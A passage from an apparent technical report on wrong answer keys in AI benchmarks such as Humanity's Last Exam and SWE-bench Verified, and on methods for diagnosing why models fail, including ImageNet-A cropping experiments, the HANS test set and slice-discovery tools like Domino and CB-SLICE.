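FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, audited Humanity's Last Exam in 2025. According to Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam*, it used its agent Crow and independent experts to check the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted around 30% of the official answers and supported around 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts the share of incorrect or misleading answers at about 29%.

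A conflict with the literature is good evidence of a problem, but not proof. The exam accepted questions based on unpublished research, so a contributor could know something not yet published. FutureHouse also had an interest in finding errors, because finding them in a famous exam is good advertising for an agent that reads papers.

Phan and colleagues, who made the exam and had the opposite interest, responded with their own check and reported that experts disputed about 18% of the answers in a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions. That figure rises to 25%, close to the FutureHouse result, if one dissenting expert is enough to count an answer as disputed. Phan and colleagues report 15.4% for the public exam as a whole.

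This gap between counting rules is unsurprising. If three reviewers each wrongly object to 10% of sound answers, independently of one another, at least one of them will object to about 27% of sound answers, but a majority will object to only about 3%. Counting a single objection as an error therefore overstates the error rate, while requiring a majority can miss an error that only one reviewer knows enough to spot.

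*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest audit and covers all 2,500 public questions. Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the written solution (the "rationale") separately. Several leading language models also made eight attempts at each question, and internal experts made the final decision. They passed 668 questions unchanged. For questions that looked repairable, two independent teams of experts proposed corrections, and the internal experts chose or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions and left 689 uncertain.

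The 73% figure overstates how much of the exam is known to be faulty. The revised questions seem to include some where only the rationale, which the exam doesn't score, needed correcting. The uncertain group includes many questions that the team couldn't settle but hadn't found to be wrong. The team limited repairs to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can usually agree on what is correct. Among the engineering and humanities questions that failed the first check, it rated about three quarters of the rationales uncertain and almost none definitely wrong.

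The scores give a better idea of how many faults mattered. Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after the revisions, and also reported results for a subset in which the question or the answer had changed. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| | All questions, original | All questions, verified | Revised questions, original | Revised questions, verified |
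|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

If scores changed only on the revised questions, dividing the gain on the whole exam by the gain on those questions gives their share of the exam. GPT-5.2 gained 10 points on the whole exam and 38 on the revised questions, which implies a share of 26%. The same calculation gives 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. So about a quarter of the text-only questions had a change that could affect scores.

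The revised questions were also easier than the rest for most of the models. The same figures imply that GPT-5.2 got about 40% of the unrevised questions right and 52% of the revised ones. For Grok 4.1 the gap was wider, at 24% and 43%. The selection rule probably explains much of this. It rejected easy questions with correct keys but let them in if the key was wrong, so correcting the key left an easy question in the set. But models also suggested some of the repairs, and experts who see a model's answer may lean towards it. We can't tell from the scores how much each explanation contributed.

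Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models in the comparison. The revisions did not clearly favour Qwen, since rival models gained about as much and the ranking hardly changed. The Qwen figures need some caution, though, because the paper gives Qwen3-Max-Thinking and Claude Opus 4.5 identical original scores on both sets of questions, which may be a copying error.

The error rates from these audits aren't comparable. FutureHouse counted conflicts with published papers in two subjects, the exam's makers counted expert objections, and the 26% includes any change to a question or answer. Some of those changes corrected only notation. In computer science, 95% of the faults that Zhai and colleagues found in the question text were notation or formatting errors, many of which may not have stopped anyone from answering. Still, all the audits found fault rates far above the 3%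 in the pool example.

Faulty answer keys will also matter more as models improve. If 15% of the keys are wrong, they account for about a quarter of the failures of a model that solves half of the remaining questions, and nearly two thirds of the failures of a model that solves 90% of them.

### When the answer key is a set of tests

Flawed tests in programming benchmarks cause a problem similar to wrong labels. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems and counts a solution as correct if it passes the tests attached to the problem. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, which found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

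OpenAI chose those problems because models failed them, so the 59.4% rate applies to a filtered set, not the whole benchmark. The lower bound for the whole benchmark is about 16%, because 82 of the 500 problems would have flawed tests even if the other 362 were all sound.

OpenAI's own models compete on the benchmark, so the company benefits when readers blame the tests for a model's failures. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which makes high scores look less impressive. The two faults may interact. If a test accepts only one way of writing the solution, a model that remembers the original code can pass where a better programmer would fail.

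### Choosing which labels to check

Some failures come from the testing software, so it helps to read the model's output before checking the label. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten language models. One benchmark's software stopped each model at the first line break. Qwen3.6 produced a line break while still reasoning, so the software recorded an empty answer. Letting the model finish and separating its reasoning from its answer raised its score by 85.9 percentage points. An adversarial filter using the original software would have kept nearly every question in that benchmark as a hard example.

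A correct answer can also lose marks because of its form. Cybersecurity companies often give the same group of hackers different names, and a scoring program that doesn't recognise an alias will mark it wrong. Changing only the method for extracting answers from the models' text altered scores by up to 79.7 points, though the median change was 1.3 points. Large effects seem to be rare, but they are easy to find by reading a few dozen outputs.

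Once these faults are dealt with, a useful warning sign is when several models agree on an answer that differs from the recorded one. Suppose three models all fail a sound question with five options. If each picked one of the four wrong options at random, all three would agree only one time in sixteen. If the recorded answer is wrong and the models are right, they will always agree. When a question has only two possible answers, all models that fail it give the same answer, so their agreement adds no information.

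Berriche and colleagues flagged 1,140 questions on which a majority of models disagreed with the recorded answer. An automated verifier with access to web search checked 998 of them. It confirmed 238 label errors (23.8%) and judged 653 to be false alarms. The other 107 apparently fell into neither group. Models often share the same misconception, much as networks of different designs fail on the same photographs. Berriche and colleagues conclude that disagreement helps in deciding which labels to check first but can't establish that a label is wrong.

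The 23.8% figure is uncertain because the verifier was also a machine and could be wrong. It also doesn't show how many errors the flags missed. If the models learned a popular falsehood that is also in the answer key, they will agree with the key and nobody will flag the question.

Whether 23.8% is good depends on how common errors are among unflagged questions, so the flagged questions should be compared with a random sample from the same dataset. If 3% of the random sample is wrong, checking flagged questions finds errors about eight times as fast as checking at random, but if 20% is wrong, the flags hardly help. A random sample of 200 is large enough to tell these cases apart but too small to give a precise rate, since six errors in 200 is compatible with a true rate from roughly 1% to 6%.

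In Land and Bikel's item response theory model, a low ceiling for a question is another warning sign that its label may be wrong or ambiguous. The ceiling is low when even the strongest models keep missing the recorded answer. This measure gives less weight than a simple majority vote to weak models that all make the same elementary mistake.

The method needs models across a wide range of ability, including some that do well. When Humanity's Last Exam was built, o1 scored 8% on it and GPT-4o scored 2.7%. With scores that low, a very hard question and a question with a wrong key produce almost the same record of failures. Before fitting, Land and Bikel also drop the questions on which every generative model gives the same answer. This can discard questions with a wrong key, where all the models give the same answer and it differs from the key. Using both checks is therefore better.

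A model's stated confidence can help to find badly worded questions. When Zhai and colleagues repaired such questions, the average confidence of the models they tested rose by 1.8 to 11.1 points, depending on the model. Unusually low confidence may therefore mean that a question lacks some information. When the answer key is wrong, a model may instead give the right answer confidently and be marked wrong. High confidence is only a weak clue, though, because models are often confidently wrong on hard questions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports calibration errors (the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy) of over 70% for most of the models tested.

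People still have to relabel the suspect examples, because none of these signs is good enough for deleting examples automatically. A position in the hard-to-learn region of a data map isn't good enough either, since rare but correctly labelled examples also end up there.

### Relabelling the suspects

A reasonable procedure has these steps:

1. Read a sample of raw outputs and correct any faults in the scoring.
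2. Flag the examples on which several models agree on the same answer and it differs from the label.
3. Mix them with a random sample, including examples that the models got right.
4. Have several qualified people answer each example without seeing the recorded label, the models' answers or the reason for its selection.
5. Sort the examples by comparing people's answers with one another and with the recorded label.
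6. Correct the wrong labels, repair or set aside the unclear examples, and keep the rest.

The fourth step matters because people who see an answer tend to look for reasons to accept it. The reviewers in HLE-Verified saw the recorded answer and its rationale. This is much faster than solving a graduate-level question from scratch, but it makes a plausible mistake easier to miss. A compromise for very hard questions is to have people solve them first, then show them the recorded solution and let them revise their answers. Keeping both answers shows how often people switched to the recorded one.

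| Result of relabelling | What it suggests | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| People agree with one another but not with the label | The label is wrong | Correct it |
| People disagree, or need information that is missing | The example is ambiguous or badly worded | Repair it if the intended meaning is clear, otherwise keep the range of answers |
| People agree with the label | The model has really failed | Keep it for diagnosis |

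Some cases are easy to sort. One medical question in Humanity's Last Exam concerned a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most eye movements. The answer key gave the reticular formation, part of the brainstem, as the site of the damage, but the nerve's nuclei are in the midbrain, so the label was wrong. A chemistry question was itself faulty because incorrect molecular masses made the stated relation between a protein and a lipid impossible to satisfy. Correcting the masses fixed the question.

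A third, harder case involves speculative decoding, in which a small language model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. The question asked how often the draft should be accepted if the same model does both. The original key gave a rate below 1, because graphics processors calculate the two passes slightly differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory, but an engineer who has measured the rate could defend the original answer. The question seems ambiguous rather than wrongly keyed, and adding "in theory" or "in practice" would fix it better than changing the answer.

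For some examples no rewording will help, because people simply interpret the same sentences differently. The person gliding with a huge parachute was such a case, with people split evenly between entailment and neutral. Forcing a single label on it would reward a model for an arbitrary choice. It is better to keep the distribution of human answers, h, and measure how far the model's probabilities, p, are from it:

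D = Σ h(y) · log₂ [ h(y) / p(y) ]

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose one model gives the parachute example probabilities of 0.50 for entailment, 0.45 for neutral and 0.05 for contradiction. Its divergence from the human answers is 0.08 bits. Another model gives entailment 0.98 and the other two labels 0.01 each, and its divergence is 2.34 bits. If the official label were entailment, both models would count as correct, although only the first gives substantial probability to both readings of the sentence.

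Estimating how people's answers are distributed takes more than a handful of labels per example. If people are evenly split between two answers, five labellers will divide five to none or four to one 37.5% of the time, so the example will often look clear. It is usually cheaper to collect a few labels for every example and then many more for only those with any disagreement, though this will miss some even splits. Disagreement can also come from carelessness, so it helps to ask labellers for a short reason. If two people give sensible reasons for different answers, the example is ambiguous.

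### How cleaning can inflate scores

Reviewing only the examples that a strong model fails introduces another bias. In the pool of 1,000 examples, the model with 92% accuracy on the sound examples would score about 89.4% because of the wrong labels. Suppose reviewers examine only its failures and remove all 28.5 mislabelled ones. They also mistakenly reject 20% of the sound labels they look at, perhaps because the questions are difficult and the official answers look doubtful. These mistakes remove 15 or 16 real failures, and the model's score rises to 93.5%, above its true accuracy of 92%.

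If the reviewers applied the same standard to all 1,000 examples, they would reject many more sound labels, but most of these would be on examples the model got right. As long as their mistakes were unrelated to the model's, the score would be about 92%. Reviewing only the failures inflates the score because mistakes made there can only help the model. The extra 1.5 points matter because they hide almost a fifth of the model's real errors, and because leading models are often only a point or two apart.

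The choice of model used to select examples for review also affects comparisons between models. If reviewers check only the examples that one company's model failed, any sound example they wrongly remove is one of that model's failures. Removing it raises that model's score relative to a rival that answered it correctly. Selecting examples that any of several models failed shares this advantage among them, but still leaves models not used in the selection at a disadvantage.

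Wrong labels that a model happens to match are a smaller problem. If reviewers check only the model's failures, these labels stay in the test and the model gets credit for mistakes. Ambiguous examples also inflate the score if reviewers delete those where the model's answer differed from the label and keep those where it guessed the label.

The remedy is for the same people to also review a random sample of the model's successes, by the same standard and without knowing which examples the model passed. The share of successes they reject shows how strict they are. If they reject 20% of the successes, most of which have sound labels, many of their objections to the failures are probably mistaken too. Publishing the scores from before and after cleaning shows readers how much the corrections changed the results.

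Zhai and colleagues included a question in the verified set only if they had positive evidence that it was sound. They argue that a flawed question can bias the results, whereas leaving out a valid one mainly reduces coverage. That is reasonable if the excluded questions are no harder than the rest, but on an exam like this, the questions that experts find hardest to verify are probably also hard for models, so excluding them would make the exam easier. It is therefore useful that Zhai and colleagues kept the 689 uncertain questions in a separate set and recorded why each was uncertain and what kind of expert could settle it.

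## Finding out why the model fails

After people have corrected the labels, the filtered set is a pile of real failures without explanations. Getting from there to a supported explanation takes four steps:

1. Read a sample of the failures and look for something they share.
2. State it as a hypothesis that another person could check, such as "the model fails when the object fills less than an eighth of the picture".
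3. Compare failure rates with and without that feature in the unfiltered pool.
4. Change the feature in individual examples, leave everything else alone, and see whether the prediction changes.

The last two steps take the most work, and published accounts of why models fail often leave them out.

### What people saw in ImageNet-A

Hendrycks and colleagues looked at tens of thousands of candidate pictures while building ImageNet-A and describe several types of failure. Networks apply some visual concepts too widely, for example by labelling bicycles and circles as tricycles, or keyboards and calculators as digital clocks. They seem to rely too heavily on colour and texture. They also associate a class with the things that usually surround it, such as shovels with snow, hummingbirds with hummingbird feeders, and garbage trucks with dumpsters. Finally, predictions can change erratically between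 frames of the same scene. Classifiers labelled different pictures of one swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

These descriptions come from inspecting the pictures and from heatmaps, which highlight the parts of a picture that contributed most to a prediction. Hendrycks and colleagues don't report how often each type occurs. The filtered pictures alone also can't show how much snow raises the risk of failure, because the filter discarded the snowy pictures that the networks got right.

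In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), Li, Li and colleagues used heatmaps more systematically. They drew 100 random pictures from ImageNet-A and applied Grad-CAM, which maps the regions supporting any chosen class. The network they tested got six of the pictures right. In about 70% of the others, the regions supporting its answer didn't overlap the labelled object. It classified one stingray as a volcano with 88% confidence, and the map for "volcano" highlighted the surroundings. The map for the correct class often did highlight the object, so the network may have had some evidence for the right answer that the background outweighed.

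This makes the background a plausible cause, but a heatmap doesn't show what the network would have predicted with a different background. Scores that rank the influence of each word in a text have a similar limit. Gabriel and colleagues, who used such scores to generate test sentences, warn that treating a single keyword as the cause of a decision may be too simple, because a language model's output also depends partly on how words combine.

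### Comparing failures with the unfiltered pool

The most common feature among a model's failures may not be the one with the highest failure rate. Suppose a model fails on 1,000 of 10,000 images, and 600 of those failures have cluttered backgrounds while 300 have small objects. If cluttered backgrounds are more than twice as common as small objects in the whole pool, the model fails at a higher rate on images with small objects.

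| Feature | Failures with it | All images with it | Failure rate with it | Failure rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluttered background | 600 | 5,400 | 11.1% | 8.7% |
| Small object | 300 | 1,000 | 30.0% | 7.8% |

Clutter appears in most of the failures mainly because it appears in most of the images. If the model failed on cluttered images only as often as on uncluttered ones, there would be about 130 fewer failures. If it failed on small objects only as often as on larger ones, there would be about 220 fewer, even though small objects are much less common than clutter.

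Even the modest effect of clutter might not be real. If 810 of the 1,000 small objects were in cluttered images, the model could fail on 30% of small objects and 7.8% of larger ones, with or without clutter, and every number in the table would be the same. Comparing cluttered with uncluttered images separately for small and large objects would test this.

These comparisons don't require labelling all 10,000 images. Once the failures are labelled, labelling a random sample of 300 successes would be enough to estimate the failure rate for small objects at between about 24% and 41%, which is imprecise but clearly above 7.8%. The sample has to come from the original pool, so anyone who has only the 7,500 published ImageNet-A images can't do this.

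Features such as size and clutter vary by degree. *GH-ESD* (2025), a method for tasks in which a model judges individual objects within a picture, scores how strongly each case fits a hypothesis. It accepts the hypothesis only if the error rises consistently with the score. A steady rise is more convincing than a gap between two groups, because the gap may depend on the cutoff between "small" and "large".

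### How selection can create a pattern

Looking only at failures can also make two independent causes seem related. In another hypothetical pool of 10,000 images, one image in ten shows a small object and, independently, one in ten shows an unusual pose.

| | Images | Failure rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 8,100 | 4% | 324 |
| Small object only | 900 | 30% | 270 |
| Unusual pose only | 900 | 30% | 270 |
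| Both | 100 | 50% | 50 |

In the pool, 10% of small objects and 10% of larger ones have unusual poses. Among the failures, 16% of small objects and 45% of larger ones do. The shares differ because a failure needs some cause, so a failed image without a small object is more likely to have an unusual pose. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox or collider bias. Someone who looks only at the failures might mistake it for evidence that small objects usually appear in ordinary poses, or that the model has two separate weaknesses that rarely occur together.

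Small objects and unusual poses can also be positively associated among the failures. If the model failed on 50% of images with both features but only 4% of all other images, 58% of the failed images with small objects would also have unusual poses, compared with 10% of the failed images without small objects. This association would reflect how the model handles the combination, but it wouldn't show how often the two features occur together in ordinary pictures.

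### Cropping the background out of ImageNet-A

Even a careful comparison of rates can miss a feature that nobody recorded, so Li and colleagues changed the pictures. Ten volunteers cropped each ImageNet-A picture to a box around the object. They dropped 127 pictures that showed several classes or had no recognisable object of the labelled class, such as an "ambulance" picture without an ambulance, leaving 7,373.

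| Network | Accuracy before cropping | Accuracy after cropping | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 25.2% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.9% | 34.8% | 31% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.1% | 49.3% | 18% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.7% | 59.6% | 27% |

The AdvProp training scheme adds perturbed pictures to the training data. Across the six networks that Li and colleagues tested, cropping removed only 18% to 31% of the errors.

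ResNet-50's starting score of zero slightly exaggerates its gain. ImageNet-A contains only pictures that ResNet-50 got wrong, so any change could only raise its score, and a freshly trained copy gets about 2% of the unchanged pictures right. But networks that weren't used to select the pictures gained about as much, which suggests that most of the effect is real.

Cropping an image to an object removes the background and also enlarges the object, because networks usually resize their input to a fixed number of pixels. Li and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by sorting the crops by size and giving each group to ResNet-50 at a resolution close to the object's original one. They then doubled the resolution.

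| Object's longer side, as a share of the picture | Images | Accuracy near original size | Accuracy at double the resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1/2 | 2,140 | 11.9% | 13.8% |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 2,213 | 23.8% | 31.0% |
| 1/8 to 1/4 | 2,034 | 19.7% | 37.6% |
| 1/16 to 1/8 | 868 | 7.6% | 27.5% |
| Under 1/16 | 118 | 0.8% | 6.8% |
| All | 7,373 | 16.9% | 27.0% |

Li and colleagues attribute the first 17 points of ResNet-50's gain mainly to removing the background and the other eight, up to 25.2%, mainly to enlarging the object. The split is approximate because the network accepts only certain input sizes and the researchers rounded up, so some objects still grew to nearly twice their original size. The background's true share is therefore probably a little lower.

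Size matters a great deal for the smallest objects, but only 13% of the objects have a longer side of an eighth of the picture or less. In 29% of the pictures the object spans more than half the frame, and ResNet-50 gets few of these right at either resolution. These pictures had less background to remove, so something else about the objects must make them hard.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of clutter from that of unusual scenery, because a crop removes both. A stingray on a beach full of towels might be hard because of the towels or because of the beach. Pasting the same stingray onto an empty beach and onto a cluttered seabed would help distinguish the two effects.

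Li and colleagues then built ImageNet-A-Plus to study the failures that remain without much background. They discarded pictures with very small objects and those that ResNet-50 could recognise after cropping. They cropped the remaining 3,286 pictures until the object filled about as much of the picture as in ordinary ImageNet photographs. EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp got 49.6% of the cropped pictures right, compared with 35.5% of the originals.

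Two trained people correctly identified 79.5% and 76.7% of a sample of 600 images, and 92% of the images were recognised by at least one of them. Two other recruits had failed a qualifying test, so these figures describe careful viewers. People still did much better than the networks, so many of the remaining failures probably involve the object itself, such as its pose or texture, or something partly covering it. It is unknown how common these failures are in ordinary photographs, because ImageNet-A-Plus went through a second round of filtering against ResNet-50.

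### Controlled changes to other inputs

With computer-generated pictures, researchers can change one thing at a time. In *Identifying Model Weakness with Adversarial Examiner*, Shu, Liu and colleagues (2020) rendered three-dimensional objects from 55 classes and let a search program choose nine settings, including the camera's position and the strength of the lighting. After each picture, the program used the classifier's response to choose the next settings. The object and its correct label stayed the same throughout.

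The search started with the object in each class that the classifier was surest about. After 500 tries, the average probability that a ResNet-34 gave to the right class had fallen from 69% to 13%. For one lamp, the search settled on strong lighting. But the search can change all nine settings together, so showing that the lighting caused the failure requires another test in which only the lighting goes back to normal. The results also describe the worst case the search could find, which may be rare in practice.

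*TRUE* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models that solve reasoning problems. A language model compares failed solutions with correct ones and proposes recurring reasons for the failures. The method then adds a suspected difficulty to problems the tested model had solved and removes it from problems it had failed, recalculating the correct answer where necessary. If, for example, adding a long calculation causes failures but removing it doesn't fix any, the calculation is hard for the model but probably didn't cause the original failures.

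Some problems contain several suspected difficulties. *TRUE* divides the effect among them with Shapley values, which average the change from adding one difficulty over all combinations of the others. The result still depends on the descriptions the language model proposed, so a cause missing from them gets no share.

### Testing named heuristics with HANS

In natural language inference, researchers can write sentence pairs on which a suspected shortcut must give the wrong answer. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) did this for three shortcuts that a model might learn from MultiNLI, based on lexical overlap, subsequences and constituents. They also counted the MultiNLI training examples that support or contradict each shortcut. The counts overlap because every constituent is also a subsequence, and every subsequence also has lexical overlap.

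| Heuristic | What it assumes the premise entails | A case where it fails | Supporting and contradicting examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence built from the premise's words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't entail "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 and 261 |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of words in the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" doesn't entail "The actor danced" | 1,274 and 72 |
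| Constituent | Any complete grammatical unit in the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" doesn't entail "The artist slept" | 1,004 and 58 |

The heuristics usually work in training, so a model can do well there without learning anything better. About half of the 261 examples that contradict the heuristics have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis. A model could handle those with another shortcut and keep the overlap rule for everything else.

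The resulting test set, HANS, has 30,000 examples. For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 examples from each template. They chose the vocabulary so that all the sentences were plausible, because a model could reject an implausible hypothesis such as "The book read the student" without looking at the premise. They also used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MultiNLI in the relevant grammatical patterns.

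A model that strictly follows a heuristic will get all the supporting examples right and all the contradicting ones wrong, which is a more specific prediction than a low average score. The four models that McCoy and colleagues trained on MultiNLI came close to this pattern, with nearly perfect scores on the supporting examples but mostly below 10% on the contradicting ones, where guessing would give 50%.

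The detailed results suggest that BERT's rule was slightly more complicated. It got every pair wrong when the subject and object had been swapped, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". But it got 39% right when the premise joined two people with "and" and the hypothesis had one of them act on the other, and 49% right on clauses that follow "if" and similar words.

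The sentences are hard for people too, but people don't fail in the same way as the model. Linguists got 97% right, and crowd workers got 76%, with almost the same accuracy on the two labels. If people had relied on them, most of their mistakes would have been on the examples that contradict the heuristics.

HANS cannot distinguish a model that relies on word overlap from one that answers "entailment" for any short, unfamiliar template sentence, because all its hypotheses reuse words from the premise. Adding similar templates with different words in the hypothesis would help separate the two. HANS also covers only the heuristics its builders thought of, whereas a filter can reveal failures that nobody predicted.

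McCoy and colleagues also tested whether the fault lay in the models' design or in their training data by adding 30,000 new examples like those in HANS to MultiNLI and retraining the same models. Most then did very well on HANS, so their design hadn't made the task impossible. The exception was a model that ignores word order, which still failed on examples where order matters.

The models might have memorised the templates, so the researchers repeated the experiment with some types of example left out of the training data. BERT handled some of the missing types well, but it misclassified every passive example that was an entailment. The new training data still included many passive examples with the opposite label. Although this data was meant to break one cue, BERT may have learned another from it, that passive premises never entail the hypothesis.

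### Automatic slice discovery

A slice is a group of examples that share a describable property, such as "trains in snow", on which a model's error rate can be measured. Slice discovery methods search for slices with high error rates, so they automate part of the work of reading cases and forming hypotheses. A widely used example is Domino, which Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, describe in three steps:

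1. **Embed.** Run every image through CLIP or a similar network trained on pictures with text. It turns images and phrases into lists of numbers in the same space, so a snowy photograph lies near the word "snow".
2. **Slice.** Group images with similar embeddings, true labels and predictions.
3. **Describe.** Average the embeddings in a group, subtract the average for its most common class, and find the phrase closest to the remainder. For a group of trains in snow, subtracting the average train should leave something close to "snow".

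The second step uses a mixture model, which gives each image a probability of belonging to each group. It looks for the groups that make the data most likely, where the likelihood of one image is

Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(z | Sⱼ) · [ P(y | Sⱼ) · P(ŷ | Sⱼ) ]^γ

Here Sⱼ is a group, z is the image's embedding, y its label and ŷ the model's prediction. Increasing γ puts more weight on grouping images with the same kind of error and less on grouping images that look alike.

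To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and brain recordings, each with a known weak slice. Some slices were rare in training, some broke a correlation the model had learned, and some had unusually many wrong labels. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, its top phrase was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice. The right phrase was among its top ten in about half of cases.

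Domino was less impressive on the slices where a correlation broke down, which are the closest to the shortcuts discussed in this report. For photographs, simply sorting images by their true label and the model's prediction worked better. This makes sense for a strong shortcut. If a bird detector relies on sky, most of its false alarms will already be images of sky without birds.

Similar searches now exist for language models. *ProbeLLM* (2026) distinguishes a single failure case from a recurring failure mode. It proposes a score that limits how many cases count for each mode, so a search gains little by finding the same fault repeatedly. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) studies the classification of toxic text. An algorithm chooses a limited number of errors to show people, who say whether each one belongs to a slice.

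### Whether the slices help people

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people draw correct conclusions from slices. Fifteen computer science students looked at groups of 20 photographs from Domino, from another method, PlaneSpot, or from a random sample of an object detector's errors. For each group, they described where the detector did badly. The researchers then collected other photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the detector's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the object in general.

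Domino's slices led to correct descriptions 73% of the time, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for a random sample of errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random sample was statistically significant. These figures cover the 136 of 180 descriptions for which the researchers found enough matching photographs.

A description that fitted most of the pictures in a slice was no more likely to be correct. Of those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of slices from the two methods. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the methods pick out the failures within a group. A slice could contain 20 trains in snow, most of them missed, even if the detector finds nearly all the other trains in snow. This is the base-rate problem again, and it is easier to overlook when one description fits most of the slice.

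People also often described the same slice differently. All three viewers gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices from the two methods, and all three disagreed for 30%. For one slice, everyone who saw it wrote that the detector missed broccoli on pizza.

These results cast doubt on some other ways of evaluating slice discovery. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) proposes a measure of slice coherence that doesn't require known weak groups, but coherence didn't predict correct descriptions in Johnson's study. In *HiBug2* (2025), all four practitioners who compared the new method with its predecessor preferred the new one. Their preference doesn't show whether they reached correct conclusions about the model.

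Several of Johnson's participants wanted to see more pictures so that they could check their guesses. *VISLIX* (2025) lets users do something like this by creating their own slices, either by searching for images or by selecting them on a plot. Johnson and colleagues also recommend searching for counterexamples, since a person who sees only pictures that fit a hypothesis will tend to believe it.

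### Tracing failures to internal features

Domino's descriptions come from CLIP, so a phrase can describe the pictures accurately without identifying what the failing model used. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, try to solve this problem with concept bottleneck models. These models first predict concepts that people can understand, such as "lake background" or "medium size", and then use those predictions to predict the class. A researcher can overwrite one concept and see how the predicted class changes.

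CB-SLICE starts by scoring how much each concept influences the model's answer on failed examples:

Tᵢ = (1 − cᵢ) · KL(ŷ with concept i set to 0 ‖ ŷ) + cᵢ · KL(ŷ with concept i set to 1 ‖ ŷ)

Here cᵢ is the model's probability that concept i is present, ŷ is its original prediction over the classes, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The method then groups the failures by their most influential concepts. To explain a group, it overwrites each concept again and selects the concepts that most affect whether an example belongs to the group.

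Konforti and colleagues compared CB-SLICE with Domino and other methods on four datasets with known weak groups. The table gives results for one type of bottleneck model. "Top ten" is the share of the slice's ten most typical pictures that belong to the known group, and "whole slice" is the share of all its pictures that do.

| Dataset | Top ten, Domino | Top ten, CB-SLICE | Whole slice, Domino | Whole slice, CB-SLICE |
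|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds on land or water) | 62% | 83% | 24% | 76% |
| CelebA (faces) | 64% | 84% | 53% | 66% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors) | 86% | 91% | 40% | 86% |
| MNIST-Sum (adding two digits) | 41% | 100% | 2% | 95% |

The comparison favours CB-SLICE in two ways. CB-SLICE groups only the failures, whereas Domino also has to handle the examples the model got right. The list of concepts also included the attributes that defined the weak groups, such as the background in Waterbirds, so the test doesn't show how well the method would find a cause that wasn't on the list.

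Some of the explanations are more specific than the known groups. In one Waterbirds slice, the model classified landbirds near water as waterbirds. The model got about 80% of landbirds on water right, so the background alone doesn't explain these errors. CB-SLICE pointed to a wrong prediction of "medium size", a concept that belongs to waterbirds in about 94% of cases. The size error and the background together seem to have caused the failures.

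The method can also distinguish failures to recognise a concept from failures to combine concepts. In one MNIST-Sum slice, the model mistook a 3 for a 2 and gave the sum as 5 instead of 6. In another, it recognised both digits as 1 but still gave the wrong sum. The researchers had coloured 90% of the pairs of ones red, and the failures were among the uncoloured pairs. More varied pictures of the digit 3 might fix the first problem, while the second calls for more uncoloured pairs of ones.

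The influence score is only a rough guide to causes, because it doesn't use the true value of the concept. If the model assigns a 99% probability to a concept that is absent, the formula gives a weight of only 1% to the change that would correct the mistake. A more direct test would set the concept to its true value and check whether the model then predicts the right class. CB-SLICE also explains the failures of a specially trained model, and an ordinary network trained on the same pictures may fail for other reasons.

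Researchers can switch off internal parts of ordinary language models. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) switches off attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Another language model then sorts the answers that became wrong. Some were incoherent, while others were fluent but lacked the necessary information. This shows which heads the model needs for a correct answer, but it doesn't show that the same heads are at fault when the model fails with all its heads working. To show that, researchers would have to change a head's output on a failed example and get the right answer.

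### What transfer supports

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that networks share weaknesses because the images in ImageNet-A, which were selected for fooling one classifier, also fool others. This describes the results correctly, but it doesn't show what the weaknesses are, and models can fail on the same examples for several reasons.

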